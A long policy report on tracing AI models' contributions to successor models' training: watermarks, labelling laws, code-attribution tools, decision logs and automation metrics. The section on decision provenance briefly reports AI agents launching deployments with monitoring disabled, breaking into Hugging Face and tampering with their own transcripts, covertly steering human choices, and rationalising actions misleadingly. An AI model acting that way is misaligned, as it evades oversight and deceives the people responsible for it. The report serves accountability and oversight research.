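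Many choices in code are forced. An open bracket has to be closed, and a function has to keep the name that the rest of the program uses. Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in most text, and says the marks tend to appear where the choice is arbitrary, as in comments.

If four fifths of the tokens in a program are forced and the rest are green at the same rate as A's prose, the excess in 200 tokens is 6 instead of 30, and z is 0.8. Reaching a z of 4.2 would take about 5,000 tokens, or several hundred lines of code.

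*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes a method called SWEET, which marks and tests only the positions where several tokens were plausible. In the example, the detector would count 40 tokens instead of 200 and find 26 green, which raises z to 1.9. It would still need about 1,000 tokens of code to reach a z of 4.2, and it would need a language model as well as the key to work out which positions to count.

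### Marking laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the audio, images, video and text their AI systems generate, in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Bristows notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

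By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Its list of signatories does not include Alibaba, whose Qwen3 model rewrote web pages for Olmo 3. Alibaba would still have to obey the law for any system it offers in the EU.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. A watermark alone is enough for free-form text, because such text "cannot transport metadata", and is required for any such text longer than 200 tokens. Companies may keep a log of their systems' output as an extra check. They may also omit the model's name and version from the metadata, so a mark that satisfies the code might identify the company whose model made a file but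 not the specific model.

The code could still help an enforcer check a crawl. Signatories must give regulators and independent researchers free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. A regulator could test a large random sample of B's crawled pages against every signatory's watermark, though it would miss text from models whose output isn't watermarked. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the watermark, because they control how the software picks each word.

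California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Legislators postponed its start to 2 August 2026. The act requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These details would be more useful to an inspector than the European minimum, but the requirement leaves out text, which makes up most of the training data discussed so far.

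China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. Companies that offer AI services to the public must add a visible label to output and a hidden label to file metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users may ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. A visible label is ordinary text, so it might survive text extraction, but splitting the document into chunks would separate the label from most of the document.

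All three laws are meant to help the public recognise AI-generated content. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) describes the aim as enabling people to tell such content from other content and verify its origin. The guidelines exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The company could probably rely on this exclusion when A rewrites pages for B, since that work is part of developing B and the public never reads the pages. The Chinese and Californian rules also concern services offered to the public. Companies therefore have little legal reason to mark what their models write for internal use, and most of it is presumably unmarked.

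### Marking internal output for lineage

A company could watermark the text that its models write for training. The software adds the mark as it picks each word, so the company could mark the output of an open-weight model like Qwen3 as well as that of its own models. It could also go further than the public schemes by giving every model version, or every large job, a separate key. An inspector could then tell which model wrote a document, even after a script had stripped the document's identifier.

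Using many keys increases the risk of a chance match. With 100 keys, the inspector runs 100 tests on each document and must raise the threshold from 4.2 to about 5.2 to keep the same overall error rate. Text that nobody has rewritten can still meet the higher threshold. At the green rate in the example, 300 tokens are enough to reach 5.2, and a typical 1,000-token document would score 9.5.

A watermark can help identify A's output even when a company has logs of what A wrote, because companies sometimes lose document identifiers by accident. Once that happens, the logs can't be used to tell which document is which, and a hash works only if the text is exactly the same. A watermark also leaves traces in a model that trains on marked text, which gives an inspector another place to look. It seems to offer little protection against deliberate evasion, however, since a dishonest company can turn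 it off.

Without the key, it is hard to check that a company really marks its output. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this with Claude. In the test, a model copies out a number and then chooses one of four fruits. If the output is watermarked, the number should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction across many prompts. Ten versions of this test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked.

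A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable 5.1, where the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the number, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable 5.1 had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, which broke the conditions set in advance. An open model without a watermark also produced a shift of 0.59 in a similar test. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the result as inconclusive, though one of the two unmarked models developed a shift of the same size after Anthropic began to mark it. An inspector with the key could instead compute the score of a sample of A's recent output directly, so a rule that relied on internal watermarks would have to provide access to the keys.

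Even then, the method would work much better on A's 2 trillion rewritten tokens than on its draft of the data loader. If the draft was 2,000 tokens long and had the same proportion of forced tokens as the earlier example, it would have scored about 2.7 when A finished it. After the engineer rewrote half of it, the score would be about 1.3, which is too low to count as evidence.

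## Tracing AI-written code through edits and refactoring

Watermarks are weak in code, so an enforcer who wants to know whether A wrote part of B's training software must rely mostly on records that programmers keep. Programmers have tracked who changed each line for decades, mainly to know whom to ask when something breaks. Their tools record who saved a change, which was a good guide to who wrote it until people began saving code written by models.

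### Code that shapes a model from outside its data

The training loop is the program that shows examples to a model, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters. A data loader supplies the examples and controls their order and how often each one repeats. In reinforcement learning, reward code scores each attempt. All of these run on top of kernels, short routines that do the arithmetic on the chips.

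This code affects what B learns, even though B never reads it. A faulty loader could skip a tenth of the documents. Reward code with a loophole could teach B to exploit the loophole instead of solving the problem.

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator that scores each attempt. The system picks programs from its database and prompts the models to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, and adds only the best correct ones to the database for further rounds.

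According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which sped up an important Gemini kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken roughly a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, another common kernel, up to 32.5% faster, and it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. Google DeepMind says that the affected training runs include those of the models underlying AlphaEvolve itself, so by 2025 AI-written code was already being used to train later models.

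A faster kernel should give the same results as the old one, apart from rounding. It would save a day in a 100-day run, but the finished model would be almost identical. This run would fail a reachability test but have a token share of zero. It would also pass a counterfactual test based on the model's scores, unless the company used the extra day for more training. A rule meant to catch acceleration would also need to measure the time saved.

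AlphaEvolve's database could provide most of a lineage record if Google saved each program's parents and the name of the model that changed it. One matrix multiplication algorithm took 15 successive mutations, so its record would have at least 15 steps between the first version, written by a person, and the result.

A case from 2026 produced much less code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Anthropic doesn't say which models the jobs were training. The fix may have been a single line, so counting lines would give it almost no weight,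 even though all those jobs depended on it.

Claude also influences code that people write. Before changes to Anthropic's codebase are merged, an automated Claude reviewer checks them for defects. If an engineer fixes a bug that the reviewer found, the new line is recorded under the engineer's name.

### Commit authors, trailers and agent logs

Most programmers use Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a commit with an author's name attached, but does not check the name. On *OpenAI's ChatGPT (fictional)*, an unofficial GitLab account page, a user gives a command that credits a commit to ChatGPT using only a name and an e-mail address the user made up. An engineer can just as easily put their own name on a model's work.

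A co-author trailer is a line at the end of a commit's description that names someone else who contributed. Some coding agents add one automatically, though users can usually turn it off. The trailer covers the whole commit, so it looks the same whether A wrote one line or a thousand.

Git's blame command lists the last commit that changed each line of a file, along with that commit's author. But as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, the command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

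Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of an AI code editor, defines records that label ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also give the model's name and version and a link to the conversation that produced the code. To find who wrote a line, a program runs blame to get the commit, looks up the record for that commit and finds the range that contains the line.

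Several of the most useful fields are optional. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record attributes the first 50 lines of a file to an AI but omits the model and the commit, and the lookup fails without the commit. The "mixed" label covers both a person's edits to AI code and an AI's edits to a person's code. It doesn't include proportions, so a share test would need more information to use it. Cursor also leaves others to decide where to store the records and how to handle merges.

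Git AI, a working open-source extension to Git, has each supported agent report the lines it has just written, and marks a person's edits between those reports as human. When someone commits the code, the tool attaches a note that maps line ranges to the sessions that produced them. The sessions, with their prompts and replies, are stored elsewhere, so an inspector would need the company to keep both the notes and the sessions.

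Git identifies a commit by a hash of its contents, so rewriting a commit gives it a new identifier, and the note would normally stay attached to the old one. A common example is a squash merge, which combines all the commits on a branch into one. Git AI detects these rewrites and rebuilds the notes. According to the project, it can match code to its original AI author even if someone reordered, split or slightly changed the code while resolving conflicts.

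The company lists `git mv`, the ordinary command for moving a file, among the tool's remaining gaps. Its June 2026 changelog, Git AI (2026), includes a fix that keeps notes on the right commits after squash merges and another for edits in Cursor that the tool had failed to attribute. Because of such errors, an inspector would need to know which version of the tool produced each record.

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, one of the companies that a loop-closure rule would cover. Outsiders can inspect the tool's source code, but a regulator might still prefer records that the company could not rewrite without detection. A smaller open-source tool, agentdiff, signs each record so that later changes could be detected.

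### What the laboratories count

Anthropic reports that it can attribute to Claude over 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026. The company calls this figure conservative because its "attribution pipeline has gaps" and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also counts scripts and experimental code.

The choice of which code to count has made a large difference before. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's earlier claim of 90%. It estimated the company-wide average at "more like 50%" of merged lines, but closer to 90% if the count included everything useful, such as single-use scripts. Those estimates rested partly on private conversations with employees. Single-use scripts matter for a loop-closure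 rule because a script that compares five learning rates can determine how B is trained, even though it never enters the codebase that Anthropic counts.

Anthropic does not explain how it counts Claude's code after a person edits it. If an engineer changes one word in a line, the line might still count as Claude's, become the engineer's or count for both. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar percentage in April for code that OpenAI's models were "authoring or co-authoring". That presumably includes lines that a model and a person both worked on.

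Google's figure is harder to interpret. In April, Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn, but he did not define the measure. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes an earlier remark by a Google employee, Paige Bailey, who described the 50% figure as code that passes review and "isn't rolled back". Her description suggests that Google counts code after it has been accepted into the codebase.

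Google has published exact definitions for an older measure, which covers suggestions in its code editor. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divided the characters that engineers accepted from the AI by the sum of accepted and typed characters, and left out anything they pasted. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, added most pasted text to the total:

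share = accepted / (typed + pasted + accepted)

In March 2025, the AI share of characters was 28.7% when pasted text was counted in the total and 70.6% when it was excluded, which means about 12% of the characters were typed and 59% were pasted. Engineers may have copied some of the pasted text from a chatbot, so the true AI share could be anywhere from 28.7%, if none of that text came from models, to 88%, if all of it did.

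This measure counts a character as AI-written when an engineer accepts it, and still counts it if the engineer later deletes it. If an engineer accepts a suggestion of 62 characters, the average length in that study, then deletes 40 of them and types 40 others, the formula gives an AI share of 62/102, or 61%. But the model wrote only 22 of the 62 characters left in the file, or 35%. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the 75% figure has the same bias.

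A single percentage of AI-written code also doesn't identify which model wrote it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that Google's engineers use Gemini, but that some Google DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's Claude Code. If the total includes code from both, it can't show which company's models helped to build the next Gemini.

### A data loader after three edits

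Suppose A writes a new data loader of 1,000 lines in one file, as 20 functions of 50 lines each, and commits it under its own name. An engineer then makes three commits by hand, none of which changes how the loader works. The first gives the variables clearer names, which changes 250 lines spread evenly through the file. The second moves 600 lines into three new files and leaves 400 in the old one. The third moves all four files to another folder.

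Blame normally follows a file that someone has moved whole, so the third commit does not change the attribution. Blame does not look for lines that moved between files unless the user asks, so it attributes the 600 lines in the new files to the engineer, along with 100 renamed lines in the old file, and only 300 lines to A. With the option that searches for moved lines, it attributes 750 lines to A and 250 to the engineer. Even this search ignores very short fragments, and it would probably miss more if the engineer had done the renaming and the moving in one commit.

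| Method | Lines traced to A | Lines traced to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blame | 300 | 700 |
| Blame with a search for moved lines | 750 | 250 |
| Blame after a squash merge of all four commits | 0 | 1,000 |
| Complete history of each function | 1,000 | 0 |

In the third row's scenario, A and the engineer worked on the same branch, which the engineer then merged as a single commit. Running blame on the main codebase would show only that commit. A's name might remain in a trailer, and Git AI's notes would still list A's lines if the tool handled the merge correctly.

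GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, counts moved lines and edited lines separately. Harding (2024) defines a moved line as one that someone cut and pasted without changing anything except the spacing before it, and an updated line as an existing line that someone changed. Under these definitions, the engineer would have updated 250 lines in the first commit, moved 600 in the second, and written none from scratch.

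Agent Trace addresses this problem with a hash of each range of lines, which still matches if the code moves. But every function in the loader contains some renamed lines, so none of the 20 would match even if A's record had a separate hash for each function.

Method-level history trackers follow functions, also called methods, instead of lines. CodeShovel starts with a function in the current code and works backwards through the commits. If the function is missing from an earlier version, the tool looks for one with a similar name, inputs and contents, including in other files. In 2021 Grund and colleagues tested it on 200 methods from 20 open-source Java projects. It recovered the complete history of 90% of the methods and 97% of all the changes to them. At that rate, it would recover the complete histories of about 18 of the loader's 20 functions.

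CodeTracker, which Jodavi and Tsantalis published in 2022, matches statements inside functions and recognises common kinds of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. On the same 200 methods, it reached 99.9% in both precision (how many of the changes it reported were real) and recall (how many of the real changes it found). However, those were all Java methods written by people. Much training software is in Python and C++, and an agent can restructure far more code in one commit than a person usually does.

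This approach can also lose track of code when a function is split in two. One half probably keeps the old history, but the other can look new unless the tracker also reports where it came from.

Function histories work best for the loader because the engineer changed names and locations but none of the logic. They would be misleading if the engineer had completely rewritten one function and kept its name. An enforcer could combine the two methods, using function histories to find every piece of code that began with A and blame to estimate how much of each piece people later changed.

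### The same algorithm in new code

Now suppose the engineer reads A's loader, deletes it and writes a new one in a different programming language. The new version keeps A's main idea, which is to group documents of similar length so that the chips waste less time on padding. The engineer wrote every line, and no tracker that compares text would connect the two programs. But if the idea makes training 5% faster, B still benefits.

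AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini could disappear from the record in this way. AlphaEvolve found a method of dividing up a calculation, and an engineer who understood the method could write a new kernel with the same advantage.

Code written by a model can also carry over a design from earlier code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI-driven port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from the language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Git blame would attribute the Rust code to whoever committed the port, and an agent's log would attribute it to a model, although much of the design was already in the Zig version.

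In the 1980s, companies copied the start-up software of IBM's personal computer by having one team describe what it did and another write new code from the description. This "clean room" method helped protect them from copyright claims because copyright covers a program's text but not its ideas. A loop-closure rule that covered only surviving text could be avoided in the same way. A company could have A invent a training method, ask a person or an exempt model to write new code for it, and show an inspector a codebase with no lines written by A.

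An inspector might still find indirect evidence. The editor or agent log could show that the engineer had A's file open while writing, or pasted it into another model's prompt. The inspector could also run both loaders on the same documents and compare their output order. If the programs matched in some arbitrary detail, such as how they break ties between documents of equal length, that would suggest copying. It would prove little that both group documents by length, because the engineer could have found that technique in a textbook.

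The company could instead record the connection when it happens, by adding a field to each commit's description for the source of the design as well as the author of the code. This is a weaker guarantee than an automatic log because it relies on the engineer to fill in the field honestly. But no existing tool appears to track ideas through a rewrite, so a rule that covers ideas would probably depend on these statements and on people willing to contradict them.

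### Guessing authorship from style

When records are missing, an enforcer can look at the code itself. Models tend to produce recognisable patterns in naming, layout and comments, and researchers have trained classifiers to detect them. In 2025 Suh and colleagues reported that existing detectors of AI-generated code performed poorly and did not generalise well. They built better ones, the best of which scored 82.55 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

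A detector with that score would be wrong about 17.5% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often on a balanced test. At that rate, it would flag about 175 of 1,000 human-written functions as AI-written. If A had written 800 of 1,000 functions, it would detect 660 of those and miss 140. These error rates are too high to establish a developer's guilt or innocence.

Detectors are more useful for estimating the total share of AI-written code in a codebase. If a detector with these error rates flags 40% of the code, the true AI share is about (0.40 − 0.175) / (1 − 0.35), or 35%. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al.) applies a similar approach to public code and estimates that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. But the correction works only if the error rates hold for the code being checked. New models write differently from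 the ones the detector was trained on, a company's style rules make everyone's code look alike, and human edits remove some signs of AI authorship.

Git AI rejects such guesses and relies only on what agents report. The company has a product to sell, but the error rates support its objection for single lines. However, its own method can't attribute code from an agent that reports nothing.

### Undeclared agent commits

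Researchers can't easily measure how often programmers commit a model's code without declaring it. They can count the trailers in public repositories, but a commit without one may be a person's work or an agent's. Before agents could edit files, people commonly pasted a chatbot's answers into a text editor, as Anthropic says its own staff did, which left no agent log. Training software may still contain pasted code from those years, under the name of whoever pasted it.

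An inspector inside a company could get a better figure by searching the codebase for every line that an agent's session logs show it wrote. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems generate extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. Cursor's customer dashboard already does something similar, using a signature of each changed line to calculate the AI share of committed code, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*.

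If the search finds a million agent-written lines in the code that trained B, and the attribution records cover 850,000 of them, then at least 15% of the agents' surviving lines went undeclared. The search would miss lines that someone edited after the agent wrote them, and lines from tools whose logs the company does not hold, such as a chatbot on an employee's own phone. It would also wrongly match very common lines, such as a lone bracket, unless the inspector excluded them.

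## Recording decisions made by AI systems

Searching agents' session logs can identify code that a model wrote, because lines in the successor model's code can be matched to lines in the logs. The same search may miss decisions the model made, since a learning rate appears in the successor's settings file only as a number and an abandoned experiment does not appear in its files at all.

Models already make many of these choices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

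### Decisions that shape a training run

To trace a decision's origin, an inspector needs to know which options someone considered, what the agent recommended, what evidence it saw, who approved the recommendation and what that person changed. The recommendation, the approver and the changes take the same form for every decision, but the options and evidence vary, as these examples for B show.

| Decision | What B's files keep | Options and evidence to record |
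|---|---|---|
| Which designs to drop | Nothing | The designs compared and the results that ruled one out |
| Learning rate and similar settings | A number | The values tried and the score for each |
| Data mixture | A weight for each source | The blends tried, the tests used and the results |
| Which documents to keep | The documents that passed | The cut-offs considered and samples of what each removed |
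| How to score attempts in reinforcement learning | The scoring code | The other rules considered and how each scored the same answers |
| Which saved model to continue from | A file path | The other saved models and their test results |
| When to stop or restart a run | A gap or repeated step in the run's log | The warnings the agent saw and the responses it considered |
| Whether to launch the full run | A command and an account name | The plan, its cost and any safety results |

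The options matter because whoever draws up a shortlist may have made most of the decision. If A tried 200 settings and showed an engineer the best five, the engineer chose from 2.5% of what A tried. Software can record the approver's changes by comparing the recommended value with the final one. If the two are identical, the approver may have been careless or the recommendation may have been right.

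Pistillo and colleagues note that a taxonomy of research decisions from the research group Epoch AI includes choosing the next experiment and committing a large amount of computing power to a project, but omits safety-critical choices such as relaxing the monitoring of agents. They suggest that the government draw up a list of consequential decisions, which might include starting an expensive pre-training run, continuing from a particular saved model or retiring a model. A loop-closure rule would probably need a longer list that also covers routine decisions, such as choosing a learning rate, that would not go to a chief executive.

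### Decision provenance and agent logs

In 2019 Singh, Cobbe and Norval proposed "decision provenance", a way to make automated systems accountable when they pass data to one another across several organisations. One program's output can trigger decisions in others, so an investigator may learn little from an explanation of a single algorithm. They therefore wanted to use provenance methods to record each decision's inputs, nature and later effects. Their proposal covers the choices people make while designing a system as well as those the system makes while running.

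A decision node in a lineage graph could follow a pattern described outside the context of training runs, with links back to the options and evidence and forward to the settings file and the run. The graph should also include design choices. If a person chose the tests that model A used to compare data mixtures, that choice limited what A could recommend.

Action logs can supply much of the information needed to record an AI agent's decisions. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for software to do something, such as open a file or start a job. The software that runs the agent can save each call with its time, inputs and result. People can then check the log to see which results the agent read before it made a recommendation.

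Companies already collect such logs on a large scale, mainly to watch for misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's figures that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people review about 50. The monitors are designed to detect harmful behaviour, so they would not be expected to flag a sensible recommendation about B's data. An inspector would have to search for the right transcript, which is much easier if each training job stores the identifier of the session that started it.

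Some common practices make the logs less useful for tracing lineage. Experiment trackers usually record the account that started a job, so an agent working under a researcher's login appears as the researcher. Giving each agent its own account, tied to a model version, would fix that. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, has conventions for logging model and tool calls, but by default they omit the content of prompts and replies. A log without that content might show that A opened a results file but not what A saw there.

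Agents' stated reasons are also uncertain evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that models can give misleading explanations or rationalise their actions afterwards. A record should therefore keep A's explanation separate from the list of files A opened before making the recommendation.

An agent can also interfere with the logs. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The logging software should therefore run outside the agent's control and store entries so that any later change can be detected.

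### Two hundred experiments and a one-minute approval

Suppose a researcher asks an agent running model A how many times model B should train on each of its three data sources, and specifies ten tests to measure success. The agent picks 200 mixtures of the data, trains a small model on each and compares their scores. It recommends that B train three times on the pages A rewrote and once on everything else. The researcher receives a 200-word summary and approves the recommendation a minute later.

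The company could record the result under "a human decided":

```
Decision:    data mixture for B
Value:       crawled 1, rewritten 3, licensed 1
Decided by:  researcher
Evidence:    200 small experiments
```

It could also record it under "a model selected":

```
Decision:     data mixture for B
Value:        crawled 1, rewritten 3, licensed 1
Selected by:  model A, version A-2026-01
Approved by:  researcher, no changes
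```

Both entries are defensible records of the same training run. A company that wanted to show human control would prefer the first, and one that wanted to advertise its progress in automation would prefer the second.

In the earlier example, repeating the rewritten pages three times raised A's share of the input from 20% to 43%, above the 25% cap, although A wrote no new text. A record of the text alone would show the higher share but not that A had proposed the repetition.

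A log of events lets the enforcer decide which label applies:

| Time | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April, 09:10 | Researcher | Sets the task, the sources and the ten tests |
| 14 April, 09:25 | A | Chooses 200 blends and starts the jobs |
| 16 April, 13:40 | A | Opens all 200 results |
| 16 April, 14:00 | A | Recommends one blend and lists four others |
| 16 April, 14:02 | Researcher | Opens the summary but no result files |
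| 16 April, 14:03 | Researcher | Approves the blend without changes |
| 16 April, 14:03 | A | Writes the weights to B's settings file |

The researcher chose the question and the measure of success, while A chose what to try and what to recommend. One law could treat the mixture as A's decision if the approver changed nothing and looked at none of the underlying results. Another could treat any approval by an authorised person as a human decision, and the same log would contain the information needed to apply either law.

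Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so the researcher had time to read the summary but not the 200 results. The short interval doesn't prove carelessness, because the researcher may have watched the results arrive over the previous two days. A complete log would show those earlier visits. A longer interval wouldn't prove that the researcher had read the results either, since someone can leave a window open for an hour without reading it.

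Keeping the full record would be cheap, since even a transcript of two million tokens would take only about 8 megabytes.

Knowing who approved a decision reveals little about who shaped it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents advised people under covert instructions to favour a particular option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Without a baseline, this figure doesn't show how much the agents influenced them, because people choosing between two equally attractive options would pick the favoured one half the time anyway. But if the agents did sway many of those choices, a record of only the final choice and the person's name would not show it.

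### How companies measure AI's part in research

Companies mostly publish figures on how much work agents do. OpenAI found that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model computation a day at the prices customers pay. Pistillo and colleagues report another OpenAI figure, 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Both numbers would rise if agents ran more experiments, even if people had chosen every experiment.

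Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who directs the work. Its automation levels run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the results. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

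Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work measured was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, to AI. The definition doesn't fully support that reading, since people still approve the output at AL4. The index also measures shares of work, and a short decision can matter more than months of coding.

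Anthropic says it used its own models to make the index's ratings. A Claude model that rates Claude's work may share its blind spots or accept Claude's account of who had an idea. If the rater relies on transcripts, it will also miss decisions researchers made in conversation or in their heads.

If the rater wrongly labeled 10% of less automated work as "AI leads" and placed 10% of AI-led work at a lower level, the true share p would satisfy 0.26 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which gives p = 20%. But a rater with that error rate would have reported at least 10% in February, when the index was below 1%. So rater error alone is unlikely to explain the rise, unless Anthropic changed the rater or much more of the work had moved close to the boundary between the two levels.

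Outside researchers could check the ratings on a random sample. With 400 pieces of work, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about four percentage points at 95% confidence, though they might still disagree about borderline cases.

A company-wide average can also hide a closed loop. If a company has 100 research projects with ten equal tasks each, and models lead 260 of the 1,000 tasks, the index is 26% whether models lead two or three tasks in every project or all ten tasks in 26 projects and none in the rest. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report automation levels for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

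Their second measure of who sets research directions covers the resources that agents can use without human approval, particularly computing power for experiments. The 200 trials would count if the agent could start them without that approval. A computing cluster can measure this use directly, so the figure depends less on judgement.

Other proposed measures for final approvals would have companies list the decisions they reserve for people, report any that an AI agent made anyway, and test how often approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals. The test could show whether people who approve a proposal in one minute are actually checking it, although they may be more careful if they suspect a test. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which.

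Of the 14 metrics Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026, the closest to a decision record is a survey of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or how to divide computing power between teams. Researchers would state whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the decision memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe the oversight. A company could add these questions to its existing approval forms, but it would choose which decisions count as high-stakes and might not include the choice of B's data mixture.

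The metrics rely on different sources, each with its own errors:

| Metric | Who or what supplies the data | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Researchers involved | They may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
| Productivity gains | Researchers | They may forget tasks that AI has taken over |
| Researchers' time | Software that classifies activity on their screens | It misses thinking away from the computer |
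| Defects in AI output | Reviewers and later tests | Companies may define defects and review differently |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Company accounts | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Company policies | Staff may grant exceptions easily |

The survey and the action log would work better together. In the example, the researcher might report deciding independently, but the log would show that A had proposed every option.

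### Proposals to require reporting

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence on AI research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation RAND, explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a company may hesitate to share such data on its own because of competition and possible regulatory or reputational consequences. They recommend standardised monitoring inside the laboratories, perhaps through industry agreements or with government help.

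Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, only developers that sign testing memorandums would have to report. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Hinton and Bengio, propose mandatory reports to governments and outside auditors. These reports could cover the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, how companies oversee that use, and how they decide to widen AI's role inside the company. OpenAI has also said companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

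Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list more specific disclosures. Developers would report which tasks their internal models do and how long those models usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). They would also report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. The data mixture would presumably count as one reviewed change, even though its approval took one minute, and an abandoned experiment might not count as a change at all.

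Charnock and colleagues also want developers to explain how internal models relate to public ones, partly so that outsiders can trace which models influence later systems. Developers could protect trade secrets by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors.

In August, the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much more uncertainty about how far it would speed up AI development and what risks it would bring. It concluded that some preparation was justified anyway and made 23 "low-regret" recommendations. The same reasoning supports keeping decision records now, because a company cannot reliably reconstruct them if a law later requires them.

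None of these proposals appears to require a full log of the events behind each decision, and summary reports would be hard to check without one. Pistillo and colleagues note that the public version of the most extensive independent assessment so far, which METR carried out at Anthropic, omitted most of the decisive evidence. An auditor with access to the logs could choose a few decisions at random, such as the choice of B's data mixture, and compare the logged events with what the company reported.

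## Pipeline logs and proof that they match the training run

An auditor who compares a company's reports with its logs still has to establish that the logs are true. Someone may have edited them, left out part of the run, or written them for a different run. Researchers have devised several ways to tie a log to a finished model, from simple hashes to complex mathematical proofs. The best can show which files went into a training run, but none can show who wrote them.

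### What trackers record

Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record each run, mainly so that engineers can compare results. An engineer adds a few lines to the training script, and the tracker stores the settings, measurements such as the model's error at each step, and output files such as saved models. Padovani and colleagues note that Weights & Biases streams this information to the cloud during the run. For the input data, a versioning tool such as DVC computes a hash of the dataset and keeps it in a small file beside the code, so that each version of the code points to one version of the data.

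For B, these tools would store the learning rate, the error curve and a hash of the training data, but they would show A's part only if an engineer decided to log it.

*SLAI T-Rex*, the July 2026 report on specialising DeepSeek's V4 models, describes how its pipeline links the records of five stages: continued pre-training, fine-tuning, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and evaluation. When a stage finishes, it writes a manifest, a file that lists the paths it used, its main settings and the stage before it. One copy stays with the output and another goes into a central registry. Someone who doubts a benchmark score can follow the manifests back to the deployed model, the converted file and the training run.

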